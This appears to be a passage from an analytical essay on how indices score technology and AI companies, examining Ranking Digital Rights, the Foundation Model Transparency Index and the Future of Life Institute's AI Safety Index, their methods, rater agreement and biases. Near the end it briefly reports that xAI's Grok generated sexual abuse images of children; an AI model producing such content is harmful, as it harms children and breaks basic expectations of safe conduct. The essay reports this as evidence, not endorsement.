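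The 2025 score reflected the missing reports and the loss of published oversight, but it could not reflect the higher rate of compliance with governments in the same way. RDR gives credit for publishing how many demands a company receives and how many it complies with, so a company that admitted obeying every demand would score as well on those indicators as one that refused most of them. X lost points on them because it did not publish the figures.

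X also kept some high marks in 2025, ranking first for disclosure about how it handles users' data and second for disclosure about how it enforces its own rules. In the same edition, RDR noted that the European Union was investigating X over poor enforcement of content moderation during wars. An investigation doesn't prove that X broke the law, but someone choosing a platform by how well it enforces its rules would learn little from X's second-place ranking.

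The score of 40 was slightly unfair to X because the company published a transparency report in September 2024, a month after RDR's cut-off date. The following August, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index* (2025) gave X credit for transparency reports but found no evidence of board or executive oversight of human rights.

### Holding a company to its word

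RDR argues that when a company breaks its promises, outsiders can use its published policy against it. Twitter's case partly supports this. Because Twitter had published transparency reports for a decade, anyone could see that it had stopped. RDR also keeps copies of the policies it scores, so a company can't erase the evidence by deleting a web page.

A published promise is much less useful if the company can rewrite it. In 2025, RDR complained that large platforms were revising their policies to justify what they already did. One example was Meta, which changed its rules that January to allow dehumanising language. RDR's indicator on content rules scores companies on how clearly they explain what they prohibit, so a company that clearly permits such language could score as well as one that clearly bans it.

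Outsiders also need a way to find out when a company breaks its own policy, so publishing a policy helps most where they can already see what the company does. Users can tell when a platform deletes their posts without notifying them as promised, but they can't easily tell when a company has failed to report a data breach, unless somebody leaks the information.

### Did companies change because of the index?

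The best evidence of RDR's influence on companies comes from its own interviews, in *Three Telecom Giants Take on Improved Human Rights Policies* (2023). Between 2020 and 2022, the South African operator MTN's score rose from 23 to 34 per cent and América Móvil's from 22 to 32. Both companies said RDR's standards were pivotal to their first transparency reports, which RDR says were also the first by telecoms companies in Africa and Latin America. MTN also began new human rights impact assessments, partly at RDR's prompting. Telefónica's head of human rights, Carlo Drauth, said an accepted benchmark helped him argue for changes inside the company.

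RDR picked three companies that had improved, and a company has some reason to flatter the organisation that scores it. Still, the transparency reports are public, and the companies described specific ways the index had influenced them. This is decent evidence that RDR changed what some companies publish, but weaker evidence that users' rights improved.

Other companies ignored the index. In October 2019 the campaign group Access Now wrote to all 24 companies in that year's edition, asking each for one improvement based on its results. Only ten had replied publicly by the following March, according to *Stepping up to the challenge* (Oribhabor, 2020). Even Twitter, the top-ranked company, didn't answer a request for comment on its key recommendation in September 2022, a month before Musk took over, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Twitter did not respond to Ranking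 Digital Rights Scorecard 2022*.

Some improvements probably had causes other than RDR's scoring. RDR attributes the Chinese platforms' gains in 2025 mainly to Beijing's crackdown on the industry and pressure from international investors. For telecoms companies, Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026) points to an EU directive on company reporting, which emphasises the areas where they improved most, such as board oversight and risk management. Comparing these companies with similar ones that RDR doesn't score would help to separate RDR's influence from these other causes.

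MTN and América Móvil climbed to second and third place in 2026, but eight of the 12 operators scored between 36 and 42. Operators ranked next to each other in that group were less than a point apart on average, so an operator's rank could change if three or four of its answers went from partial to full.

The sector's gains were also mostly in governance. All 12 operators now disclose some kind of human rights or risk assessment, but none publishes data on the content or accounts it restricts for breaking its rules. Eleven have published principles or human rights commitments on AI, but only Telefónica and Telenor described detailed procedures for monitoring how they use it.

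## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: one hundred yes-or-no questions

Since 2023, a team led from Stanford University has applied much the same approach to AI developers. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers answer 100 yes-or-no questions about what each company has disclosed, and every yes earns one point. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that people can use for many tasks.

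The team published editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The table shows the scores of the 13 companies in the latest edition. Since 2024 the team has asked companies to write their own reports on what they disclose. In 2025 it wrote the reports for six companies that didn't write their own.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
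| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Index team |
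| xAI | – | – | 14 | Index team |
| **Average of all companies scored** | **37** | **58** | **41** | |

The averages for 2023 and 2024 include some companies that the team no longer scores.

### How the scoring works

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) sorts the original questions into three groups. The 32 "upstream" questions cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and the people who label the data. One of these is whether the company discloses its data workers' wages. Another 33 questions cover the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks. The remaining 35 "downstream" questions cover how the company distributes the model and what happens when people use it.

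The team cited Ranking Digital Rights' index of companies and the United Nations' Human Development Index as examples of the method. The journal version, *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), added others, including Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index. Ranking Digital Rights' index is the most similar, since in 2023 the Stanford team also relied only on public information, even when companies contested their scores. The main difference is that the Stanford team gives no half marks.

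The first edition covered ten companies, each judged on one flagship model. Two researchers separately answered all 100 questions for each company, recording a source and a reason for every answer. They agreed 85.2 per cent of the time. That sounds high, but two people who answer yes or no at random will also agree fairly often. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

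κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their kappa was 0.67, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55 per cent of the answers:

(0.852 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.67

The scorers' agreement was therefore about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect. They discussed the cases where they disagreed until they settled on an answer.

The scorers had disagreed on about 15 questions per company. If each of those was equally likely to be scored yes or no, a company's score would have a standard deviation of √(15 × ¼), or about 1.9 points. OpenAI's one-point lead over Stability AI in 2023 was therefore within the scoring error, while Meta's 42-point lead over Amazon was far outside it. Agreement rose to 89.4 per cent in 2025, so this source of error is now slightly smaller.

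Companies then had two weeks to object. In 2023, eight of the ten did, contesting about nine answers each, and their scores rose by 1.25 points on average.

### Fixed questions still involve judgement

A researcher checking whether a company has published the size of its training data has much less discretion than a V-Dem expert, so strict and lenient scorers will usually give the same answer.

The Stanford centres that house the index have partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM came first in 2025. Kevin Klyman, one of the index's leaders, took a job at Google that October, after the team had finalised the scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses these conflicts of interest. A sceptical reader can also check IBM's points against its published report, which nobody could do with an unexplained expert grade.

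Each question is worth one point, so whoever chooses the questions also decides how much each topic counts. In the 2023 edition, a company could score up to seven points for describing its data workers but only two for giving outsiders access to its data.

The 2025 results for DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models for anyone to download, and OpenAI show how much this choice matters.

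| Share of available points, 2025 | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | 44% | 0% |
| Information about the model | 75% | 0% |
| Risks | 20% | 60% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 20% | 80% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 71% |
| **Total score out of 100** | **32** | **35** |

OpenAI scores three points higher than DeepSeek, but the two companies are open about almost completely different things. DeepSeek would have scored higher if the index had included a few more questions about how companies build their models and a few fewer about monitoring. For someone who wants to know how a company handles risks, the rows on risk are more useful than the total.

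The team also has to decide how much information is enough for a point. In 2023 it usually rounded up when a disclosure seemed worth half a point, and it gave points to companies that explicitly said they did not share the information. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that companies could exploit this generosity.

A rule from 2025 has a similar weakness. A company can get a point by explaining that it doesn't have the information and naming the business that does. This is probably why Writer, which sells AI to other businesses, got all five points for usage data, including one for the amount of usage. According to Wan and colleagues, no company published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Anthropic got three of the five points, although readers would learn more about how people use AI from the findings it had released from a million conversations with its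 models.

### The EleutherAI critique

In the month the index launched, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert and three co-authors published a detailed attack on it, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023). It appeared on Lambert's own site and on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models. Their main complaint was that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product, and that it rewards paperwork.

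For these critics, transparency means that outsiders can obtain a model's training data and its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Researchers can then test a company's claims for themselves. EleutherAI calculated that releasing both was worth only 3 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 48, even though OpenAI had refused to reveal the model's size, its training method or how it had assembled the data. The critics wrote that GPT-4 deserved a zero from a researcher's point of view.

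The index team replied, in correspondence that EleutherAI quoted in a revised version of the critique, that companies that release their weights score points on six questions. The critics found that GPT-4 had earned five of those six points even though OpenAI had not released its weights. They also corrected their first version, which had said that the index did not reward open weights at all.

The critics are right that the index undervalues weights. With the weights, outsiders can repeat a company's tests for dangerous abilities instead of relying on its statement that it ran them. But a zero for GPT-4 goes too far. OpenAI had published its usage rules and the risks it had found, which are useful to customers and regulators. Outsiders also can't learn from the weights how much a company paid its data workers.

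Much of the critique concerned BLOOM-Z, an open model built by BigScience, a large research collaboration. The index gave it 53, and the critics rescored it at 85 (87 in their first version). They said the scorers had overlooked facts in the model's research paper, such as who owned the computers. They also argued that more than ten questions made no sense for a free research model. For example, nobody can count the people affected by a model that anyone may download and run privately.

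The critics acknowledged that they had all worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions involved in it. Two members of the index team had also contributed to BigScience, so both sides had ties to the project. Still, people rescoring their own project are likely to be generous, and 85 is probably too high.

Even so, the gap between the two scores suggests that fixed questions don't guarantee consistent answers. Scores of 53 and 85 mean the two groups differed on at least 32 of the 100 questions, so they agreed on at most 68. The team's own pairs of scorers agreed on about 85 questions. Colleagues who drafted the questions together will share an understanding of what counts as a yes, but outsiders may not share it, so the team's agreement rate probably overstates how often any two informed people would give the same answer.

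The critics also predicted that the index would become a "pay-to-win game", in which large companies hire staff to write something for every question. IBM's 2025 report partly supports this prediction, since almost every disclosure copies the format of the team's sample answers. But IBM also disclosed information that hardly any other company gives. It named the sources of its licensed data, released code for training and running the model, and estimated that the model cost about $10 million to build. The scorers don't verify such figures, so IBM would get the point for cost even if its estimate were wrong.

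The prediction that large companies would benefit most has not come true. Google, Meta and OpenAI scored about half as high as AI21 Labs and Writer in 2025, despite having far more staff.

The team addressed some of the criticisms in that edition, and Lambert was among the outside reviewers of its new questions. The team now accepts that outsiders can reproduce a company's tests only if the company releases its code and prompts. EleutherAI had objected that developers who rent computers may not know how much energy they use, and those developers can now earn the point by naming the provider that has the information. The team also scores only companies, not academic or non-profit developers.

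It kept the balance that the critics cared about most. Publishing the weights still directly earns one point, and giving an outsider access to the training data earns another. That is partly why DeepSeek can let anyone download a model and still rank below OpenAI.

### Does writing your own report raise your score?

After the first edition, the team proposed in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) that companies regularly publish structured accounts of their practices. To show what such a report could look like, the team had to combine examples from nine developers. It then asked 19 companies for reports, and 14 agreed.

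The index kept the same questions in 2024 but changed its method. It had scored companies in 2023 on what researchers could find in public documents, and now scored them on what they were willing to put in writing when asked. Companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 questions, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise in the average score.

Readers did gain from this, because the team published the reports. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), at least one company met the standard on 96 of the 100 questions, up from 82 the year before. But some of the new statements were easy to make. Several companies said they used no human labour to create training data, so they had no wages or working conditions to describe.

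In 2025 the team asked 23 companies to write reports, and only seven agreed. One company that declined said its staff were too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. The team itself wrote reports for six companies it considered too important to leave out.

The researchers searched for companies' disclosures by hand and with an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 questions per company, and missed information that they had found on 8. It also returned irrelevant material, so people had to check its results. Not every missed document would have earned a point, but the comparison suggests that the earlier 2023 scores, which relied on searching by hand, were somewhat too low. It also makes EleutherAI's complaint about overlooked documents more believable.

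The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 in 2025, and the other six averaged 25. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to information that their team couldn't have found, and conclude that a company's score depends considerably on its effort. On 59 per cent of the upstream questions, only companies that wrote their own reports scored a point.

Companies that write their own reports may instead score higher because they are more open anyway. Wan and colleagues checked this using six questions on which a company can score only by publishing something anyone could find, such as the model's weights or a log of changes. Writing a report shouldn't help with these questions, but companies with their own reports still averaged 4.6 points out of 6, against 3.5 for the others.

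That is a gap of 18 percentage points, compared with 29 on the whole index. If the six questions were typical, selection would explain about three-fifths of the 29-point gap. This is a rough estimate, because the questions may not be typical and 13 companies is a small sample. But Wan and colleagues, who mention selection as a second explanation, probably give it too little weight.

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, also account for much of the gap. Without them, the companies that wrote their own reports average 36.5. Business customers may well demand to know what data went into a model before they build a product on it. The three companies may also have less to protect. IBM's model cost $10 million, while Bommasani and colleagues said the most capable models could cost hundreds of millions. Wan and colleagues found that companies reveal least about the models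 thought to use the most computing power.

The best evidence that effort affects scores is how much they rose after companies replied to the team. When the team sent out its initial 2025 scores, companies corrected or added to about 19 answers on average, and within a few weeks their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Selection can't explain these gains, because the same companies were scored both times.

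A 9.7-point increase is about the gap between Google in fifth place and Meta in ninth, so a company that ignores the team's emails could lose several places without being any more secretive in its ordinary publications. Anthropic didn't write a report, but it corresponded with the team at length and scored higher than four companies that wrote one.

The team could directly measure how many points each company gains by writing its own report. It would prepare a report on every company before opening the company's version, then score both. This would take more work, but the AI agent should make the searching easier.

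### How much of the fall in 2025 was real?

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the latest results, in which the average score fell from 58 to 41. Wan and colleagues list four possible causes: different companies, different questions, different ways of reporting and real changes in disclosure. They don't estimate how much each one contributed.

About 11 points of the 17-point drop in the average score came from the change in companies. Five companies left the index after 2024, and their scores that year had averaged a little over 60. The four newcomers averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only from 55 to 49, which leaves 6 points for everything else.

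Some of those 6 points must come from the new questions. Only nine of the 100 are unchanged, while the team adapted 36 and wrote 55 from scratch. The team deliberately made several questions harder. A company could once get a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for. A few questions became easier. For example, companies now need to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data.

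Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell 37 points, the largest drop of all, and some of that drop may be because it didn't write its own report.

The scores alone therefore can't show whether the nine companies became less transparent overall, just as RSF's scores can't show how much of the 2022 drop was real. Separate totals for the nine unchanged questions would help, though nine questions are too few for a good index.

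Disclosures that companies have stopped making are better evidence because they don't depend on how the team awards points. Wan and colleagues give several examples.

| Company | What it disclosed in 2024 | What it disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Training data of 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of words) | No figure |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure provided the computing power | No provider |
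| Meta | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips used in training | The type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number of chips |
| Mistral | The weights of its flagship model, Mistral 7B | No weights for its flagship model, Medium 3 |

AI21 Labs stopped publishing its figures for computing power, energy use and carbon emissions, although it still had the third-highest score. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its 2025 flagship, and no longer listed the kinds of behaviour it had trained the model to avoid. OpenAI had explained in 2024 how it detected and punished misuse, but said much less about this in the documentation for its newer model, o3.

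These examples were chosen to illustrate decline, so they don't show how common it is. They also compare different models. If Mistral had a suitable model with public weights, its 2025 entry would have looked more open had the team picked that model as the flagship.

Still, Meta and OpenAI clearly revealed less about their new flagship models than about their old ones. They had been the two highest-scoring of the six companies that appear in all three editions, and by 2025 they were the two lowest. IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16, even though most of the questions were new and many were harder. The evidence supports a decline at several prominent companies much better than it supports a 17-point fall across the industry.

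The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest, and its scores are for models that were the companies' flagships in May 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) have since published their paper in a journal, but without new scores. They had expected disclosures about training data to improve by the 2026 edition, because the European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they use, with penalties from August 2026.

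## The AI Safety Index: seven experts grading nine companies

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, seven experts read the same evidence about nine companies, judge for themselves how much each part matters, and give letter grades. They therefore decide much of what the Stanford team settles in advance with its 100 questions. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year. It says it wants to create "reputational pressure", because competition may reward companies for putting profit before safety.

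### From evidence to grades

The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains. Each domain makes up a sixth of the total score, however many indicators it contains.

| Domain | What it covers | Indicators | Share of total per indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders | 6 | 2.8% |
| Current Harms | Safety test results, privacy, incidents, military use | 9 | 1.9% |
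| Safety Frameworks | Published plans for managing severe risks | 4 | 4.2% |
| Existential Safety | Strategy and research for controlling far more capable AI | 4 | 4.2% |
| Governance and Accountability | Legal structure, whistleblowing | 4 | 4.2% |
| Information Sharing | Openness about models, voluntary commitments, lobbying | 10 | 1.7% |

The right-hand column assumes that reviewers weight the indicators within a domain equally, though they can weight them differently. According to the Future of Life Institute, one reviewer in July 2025 gave extra weight to who has the power to act on risks, because understanding a risk is of little use if nobody in the company can act on it.

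The institute's staff collect the evidence. For the latest edition, they used company documents, research papers, test results and news reports up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters that companies rarely disclose, such as how they handle whistleblowers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

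Staff then arrange the evidence in sheets, with an entry for every company on every indicator. One indicator covers system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. The sheet records that Anthropic publishes its prompts, but also that the programmer Simon Willison found the published text omits the descriptions of the model's tools. xAI also publishes prompts, and the sheet lists the other seven companies as having no transparency.

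Reviewers grade only the domains in their own field. They give each company one letter per domain and don't grade the indicators separately. The sheets describe what each letter should mean. In governance, for example, a C means basic accountability mechanisms with limited clarity or inconsistent application, and an F means no credible framework.

The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0.7 for a D− and 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores:

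total = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ + d₆) / 6

The Future of Life Institute also turns the averages back into letters, apparently by rounding down. In December 2025 it gave DeepSeek 1.67 for Current Harms and a D+, although 1.67 is much closer to a C− (1.7) than to a D+ (1.3). An F therefore covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7. Both 2025 editions printed the domain scores as well as the letters, but the July 2026 edition prints only the letters.

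### Four editions

The first edition was the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), which covered six companies. The table shows every company's score and rank since then.

| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (1st) | 2.64 (1st) | 2.67 (1st) | 2.66 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (3rd) | 2.10 (2nd) | 2.31 (2nd) | 2.28 (2nd) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (2nd) | 1.76 (3rd) | 2.08 (3rd) | 2.01 (3rd) |
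| Meta | 0.65 (6th) | 1.06 (5th) | 1.10 (6th) | 1.32 (4th) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (4th) | 0.62 (6th) | 1.12 (5th) | 0.88 (5th) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (8th) | 0.87 (6th) |
| xAI | 0.75 (5th) | 1.23 (4th) | 1.17 (4th) | 0.65 (7th) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (7th) | 1.02 (7th) | 0.47 (8th) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (9th) |
| **Reviewers** | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| **Indicators** | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |

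Anthropic has come first every time, by at least 0.36 points, and the same three companies have always filled the top three places. Since July 2025, the third-place company has been more than half a point ahead of the fourth. Anthropic came first in July 2025 even though it did not answer the survey.

Some of this stability may come from the reviewers. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have sat on all four panels, and people tend to stick to their opinions. But the gaps at the top are large enough that the order there wouldn't change if a few reviewers changed their minds.

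The other rankings are much less stable. In December 2025, the companies ranked fourth to eighth were within 0.19 points of one another. Seven months later, xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Alibaba had risen from eighth to sixth even though its score fell from 0.98 to 0.87, because xAI and DeepSeek each lost about half a point and dropped below it.

### Z.ai and Alibaba: one grade apart

Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba in July 2026, but the domain grades alone would have put Alibaba ahead.

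| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | F | F |
| Current Harms | C− | C− |
| Safety Frameworks | D− | D− |
| Existential Safety | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability | F | **D−** |
| Information Sharing | D | D |
| **Total score** | **0.88** | **0.87** |

Alibaba's letter grade is higher than Z.ai's in governance and the same in the other five domains. Averaging the letters would give Alibaba 0.68 and Z.ai 0.57. The published totals can still be right, because companies with the same letter can have different scores. Z.ai must have outscored Alibaba in at least one of those five domains by enough to make up for governance, but nobody outside the institute can see which.

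A tiny change in the grading could have reversed the order. Suppose that k reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises Alibaba by a single step, from C− to C. Most steps are worth 0.3 points. The domain average rises by 0.3/k, and the total by a sixth of that:

change in total = 0.3 / (6k)

With four reviewers, this comes to 0.3/24 = 0.0125, which would raise Alibaba from 0.87 to 0.8825 and put it ahead of Z.ai. The institute rounds its totals, so the real gap could be as much as 0.02. One step would probably be enough to close it, and two certainly would.

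The step from F to D− is worth 0.7, so it matters more than twice as much.

| Reviewers in the domain | Effect of an ordinary step | Effect of F to D− |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.007 | 0.017 |

Reviewers had good reason to disagree about whether a company that discloses little should get an F or a D−. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral have published very little about their governance. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that there were no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers. The choice between the two grades depends on how a reviewer treats missing information, and it can decide which company ranks fifth.

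### How many people grade each domain?

The institute's description of its grading doesn't include the number of reviewers in each domain, but the decimals in the older editions' scores are a strong clue. The average of two letter grades is always a multiple of 0.05, as were all 28 scores in Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks and Governance in July 2025. The Existential Safety scores fit three graders. All seven Information Sharing scores were exact letter values, such as 3.7 and 2.3, which is what a single grader would produce.

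Six people sat on that panel, but probably only two of them graded most domains, and one person may have decided a sixth of the total. Changing that person's grade by one step would have moved a company's total by 0.05.

The Future of Life Institute required at least three graders for every domain in its December 2025 edition. The decimals in the scores are consistent with more than three graders in most domains, but the Current Harms scores appear to come from exactly three. The July 2026 edition doesn't repeat the rule, and its scores have no decimals, so outsiders can't estimate the number of graders in the same way.

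The grades are therefore less robust than a panel of seven or eight distinguished names suggests. With two or three graders, a domain score has a large standard error, and one reviewer's unusual view of a company can change the score substantially.

### Conduct, evidence or method?

A company's score can change when its behavior, the institute's evidence, or the scoring method changes. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 in the second half of 2025, more than any other company's.

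| DeepSeek | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | Effect on total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 0 | 1.00 | +0.17 |
| Current Harms | 0.85 | 1.67 | +0.14 |
| Safety Frameworks | 0 | 0.55 | +0.09 |
| Existential Safety | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.35 | 1.14 | −0.04 |
| Information Sharing | 0 | 1.74 | +0.29 |
| **Total** | **0.37** | **1.02** | **+0.65** |

Some of the rise reflects changes in DeepSeek's conduct. The institute reported that the company's employees had become more outspoken about the risks of advanced AI, and that the company had helped write standards for managing those risks. Both changes are good reasons for a higher mark in Information Sharing.

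But the institute assessed the same DeepSeek model, R1, in both editions. DeepSeek's score for safety frameworks rose from 0 to 0.55, although it hadn't published one either time. Its score for risk assessment rose by a point, although in December the institute was still urging it to publish basic test results.

The method had changed in several ways that favoured DeepSeek. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute admitted that its approach was "rather Western-centric", because it rewarded voluntary self-regulation while Chinese companies face binding rules. In December it added an explanation of Chinese law to the evidence sheets. It also dropped two tests of how well models resist attack. In July it had reported that DeepSeek's model failed such tests especially often. Two reviewers joined the panel, including Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. DeepSeek's original zero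 for Information Sharing may also have come from one person.

Taking Chinese law into account was a reasonable correction, but most of DeepSeek's rise probably came from that change in scoring rather than from changes at the company.

The fall to 0.47 in July 2026 is harder to explain. The institute assessed a newer model, V3.2, and added two indicators to Current Harms, one for serious incidents and one for military use. On the second, DeepSeek faces American allegations that it supports the Chinese military. But DeepSeek's letter grades also fell in Risk Assessment, Governance and Information Sharing. The institute didn't report that the company had given up any practice, and the sheets still explained Chinese law.

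Six of the seven reviewers had also sat on the December panel. The institute could recalculate the drop in DeepSeek's score using only grades from reviewers who marked the same domain both times. A similar drop would rule out a change of reviewers as the cause.

xAI's fall of 0.52 owes a lot to missing evidence. In December its survey response described who oversees whistleblowing and how the company protects complainants. It didn't answer the next survey, and its governance grade dropped from D to F. Its fall in Information Sharing, where answering the survey is itself an indicator, cost it between 0.15 and 0.20 points.

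Reviewers cited reports that xAI's Grok had generated sexual abuse images of children on a large scale. Because a domain score can't go below 0, a company that already has an F can lose few more points, however badly it behaves. xAI had only 0.57 for Current Harms in December, so the scandal could have lowered its total by at most 0.10 through that domain.

Moving an indicator between domains can also change domain scores. In July 2025, lobbying on AI laws was part of Governance, and reviewers gave it a lot of weight. They credited Anthropic and Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, with supporting a Californian AI safety bill, and marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against regulation. In December the institute moved the indicator to Information Sharing.

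| Governance score | July 2025, with lobbying | Dec 2025, without lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.70 | 2.82 |
| xAI | 1.85 | 1.20 |
| OpenAI | 1.70 | 2.54 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Meta | 0.85 | 1.28 |

Grades fell for both companies whose lobbying records had helped them and rose for all three whose records had hurt them. Other things also changed, such as OpenAI settling its new legal structure and Google DeepMind sharing its whistleblowing policy. Still, someone who read only the domain grades would conclude that Anthropic's governance had got much worse in five months, when much of the drop may come from a change in where the index counts lobbying.

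### A strict panel lowers grades more than ranks

The reviewers are pessimistic. In a statement the Future of Life Institute published with the July 2026 results, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that companies now plan to release new systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

The same panel grades every company, whereas RSF's respondents differ by country, so the panel's strictness should have little effect on the order. The December 2025 scores allow a rough test of this. Reviewers grade Existential Safety more harshly than any other domain, and the institute gives it a sixth of the total even though it says leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address the subject. Leaving it out would raise every company's score, with Anthropic going from 2.67 to 2.96, a B−, but all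 eight companies would stay in the same order.

A stricter panel can change the ranking at the bottom of the scale, because no company can get less than an F. Suppose one company has a B in one domain and Fs in the other five, for a total of 0.50, while a second has a D− in all six, for 0.70. If the panel grades 0.7 points lower in every domain, the Fs stay at 0, so the first company falls to 0.38 while the second falls to 0, and their order reverses. In July 2026 six of the nine companies had an F for Existential Safety, so this floor affects much of the table.

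Headlines about grades depend heavily on how strict the graders are. The institute announced that three companies had failed, but xAI missed a passing D− by only 0.05 points. With four graders per domain, xAI would have passed if two of its Fs had been D−s. OpenAI's score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, but this lowered its overall grade from C+ to C, which the scorecard marks with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, but it has no arrow because its grade stayed at C.

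Different people may have graded different domains, so the finding that existential safety is the industry's weakest area could also reflect stricter graders. The written comments help because reviewers found that even the leading companies had no explicit safety strategy, which a reader can check without trusting the grades.

The reviewers' priorities can also affect the order, since a panel that cares strongly about supporting regulation will favour Anthropic over OpenAI.

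### When an advocacy group sets the questions

Like RSF, the Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group that rates the organisations it wants to change. It campaigns on AI under the slogan "Fighting for a human future".

The Future of Life Institute's campaigning enters the score directly through an indicator that gives companies credit for endorsing the October 2025 superintelligence statement. The statement calls for a ban on developing AI far beyond human abilities until there is broad scientific consensus that companies can do it safely, and strong public support. The institute says it issued the statement, but the July 2026 edition's definition of the indicator calls the statement an open letter with a broad coalition behind it and doesn't mention the institute's role.

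The evidence sheet records that Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, has signed. Six employees at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI have also signed, but none of those companies' leaders have. The sheet lists nobody from the other five companies.

Another indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. If a reviewer weighted all ten Information Sharing indicators equally and marked each on the usual scale, the difference between an A and an F on one of them would be 4.0/60, or about 0.07 points of a company's total. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba did neither. Together the two indicators could therefore be worth 0.13 points to Z.ai, thirteen times its lead over Alibaba. The real effect may be much smaller, because reviewers are free to ignore both indicators, but even a tenth of 0.13 points would explain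 why Z.ai came fifth.

The survey indicator is easier to defend, since the institute publishes the answers and readers learn something from them. The statement indicator measures whether a company agrees with the institute's policy, and a company could have excellent safeguards but think a ban is a mistake. The institute could report who has signed without counting signatures towards the grade.

Reviewers' campaigning raises a similar problem. Revanur is the president of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation, and the index grades companies on how they engage with such regulation. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. That claim is fair if "conflicts" means financial ties, and it would be hard to find a panel of experts without opinions on AI safety. But the index would be more convincing if reviewers who campaign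 on AI laws did not grade companies' lobbying.

### Claims that nobody checks

The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. One evidence sheet cites Anthropic's own survey response for the claim that the company has put most of its safety framework into practice. If that response overstates the company's progress, every reviewer who relies on it will grade too high.

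Honest answers can also hurt a company's grade. OpenAI said in its survey response that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. A company that ignores the survey avoids such an admission. Unless reviewers treat silence as harshly as a bad answer, companies with bad answers have a reason not to reply.

On the same indicator, the entries for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are identical. They describe what Chinese law requires companies to report, but nothing any of the three has done. The institute says these companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. A reviewer can reasonably give credit for legal requirements, but the evidence doesn't show which of the three handles incidents best.

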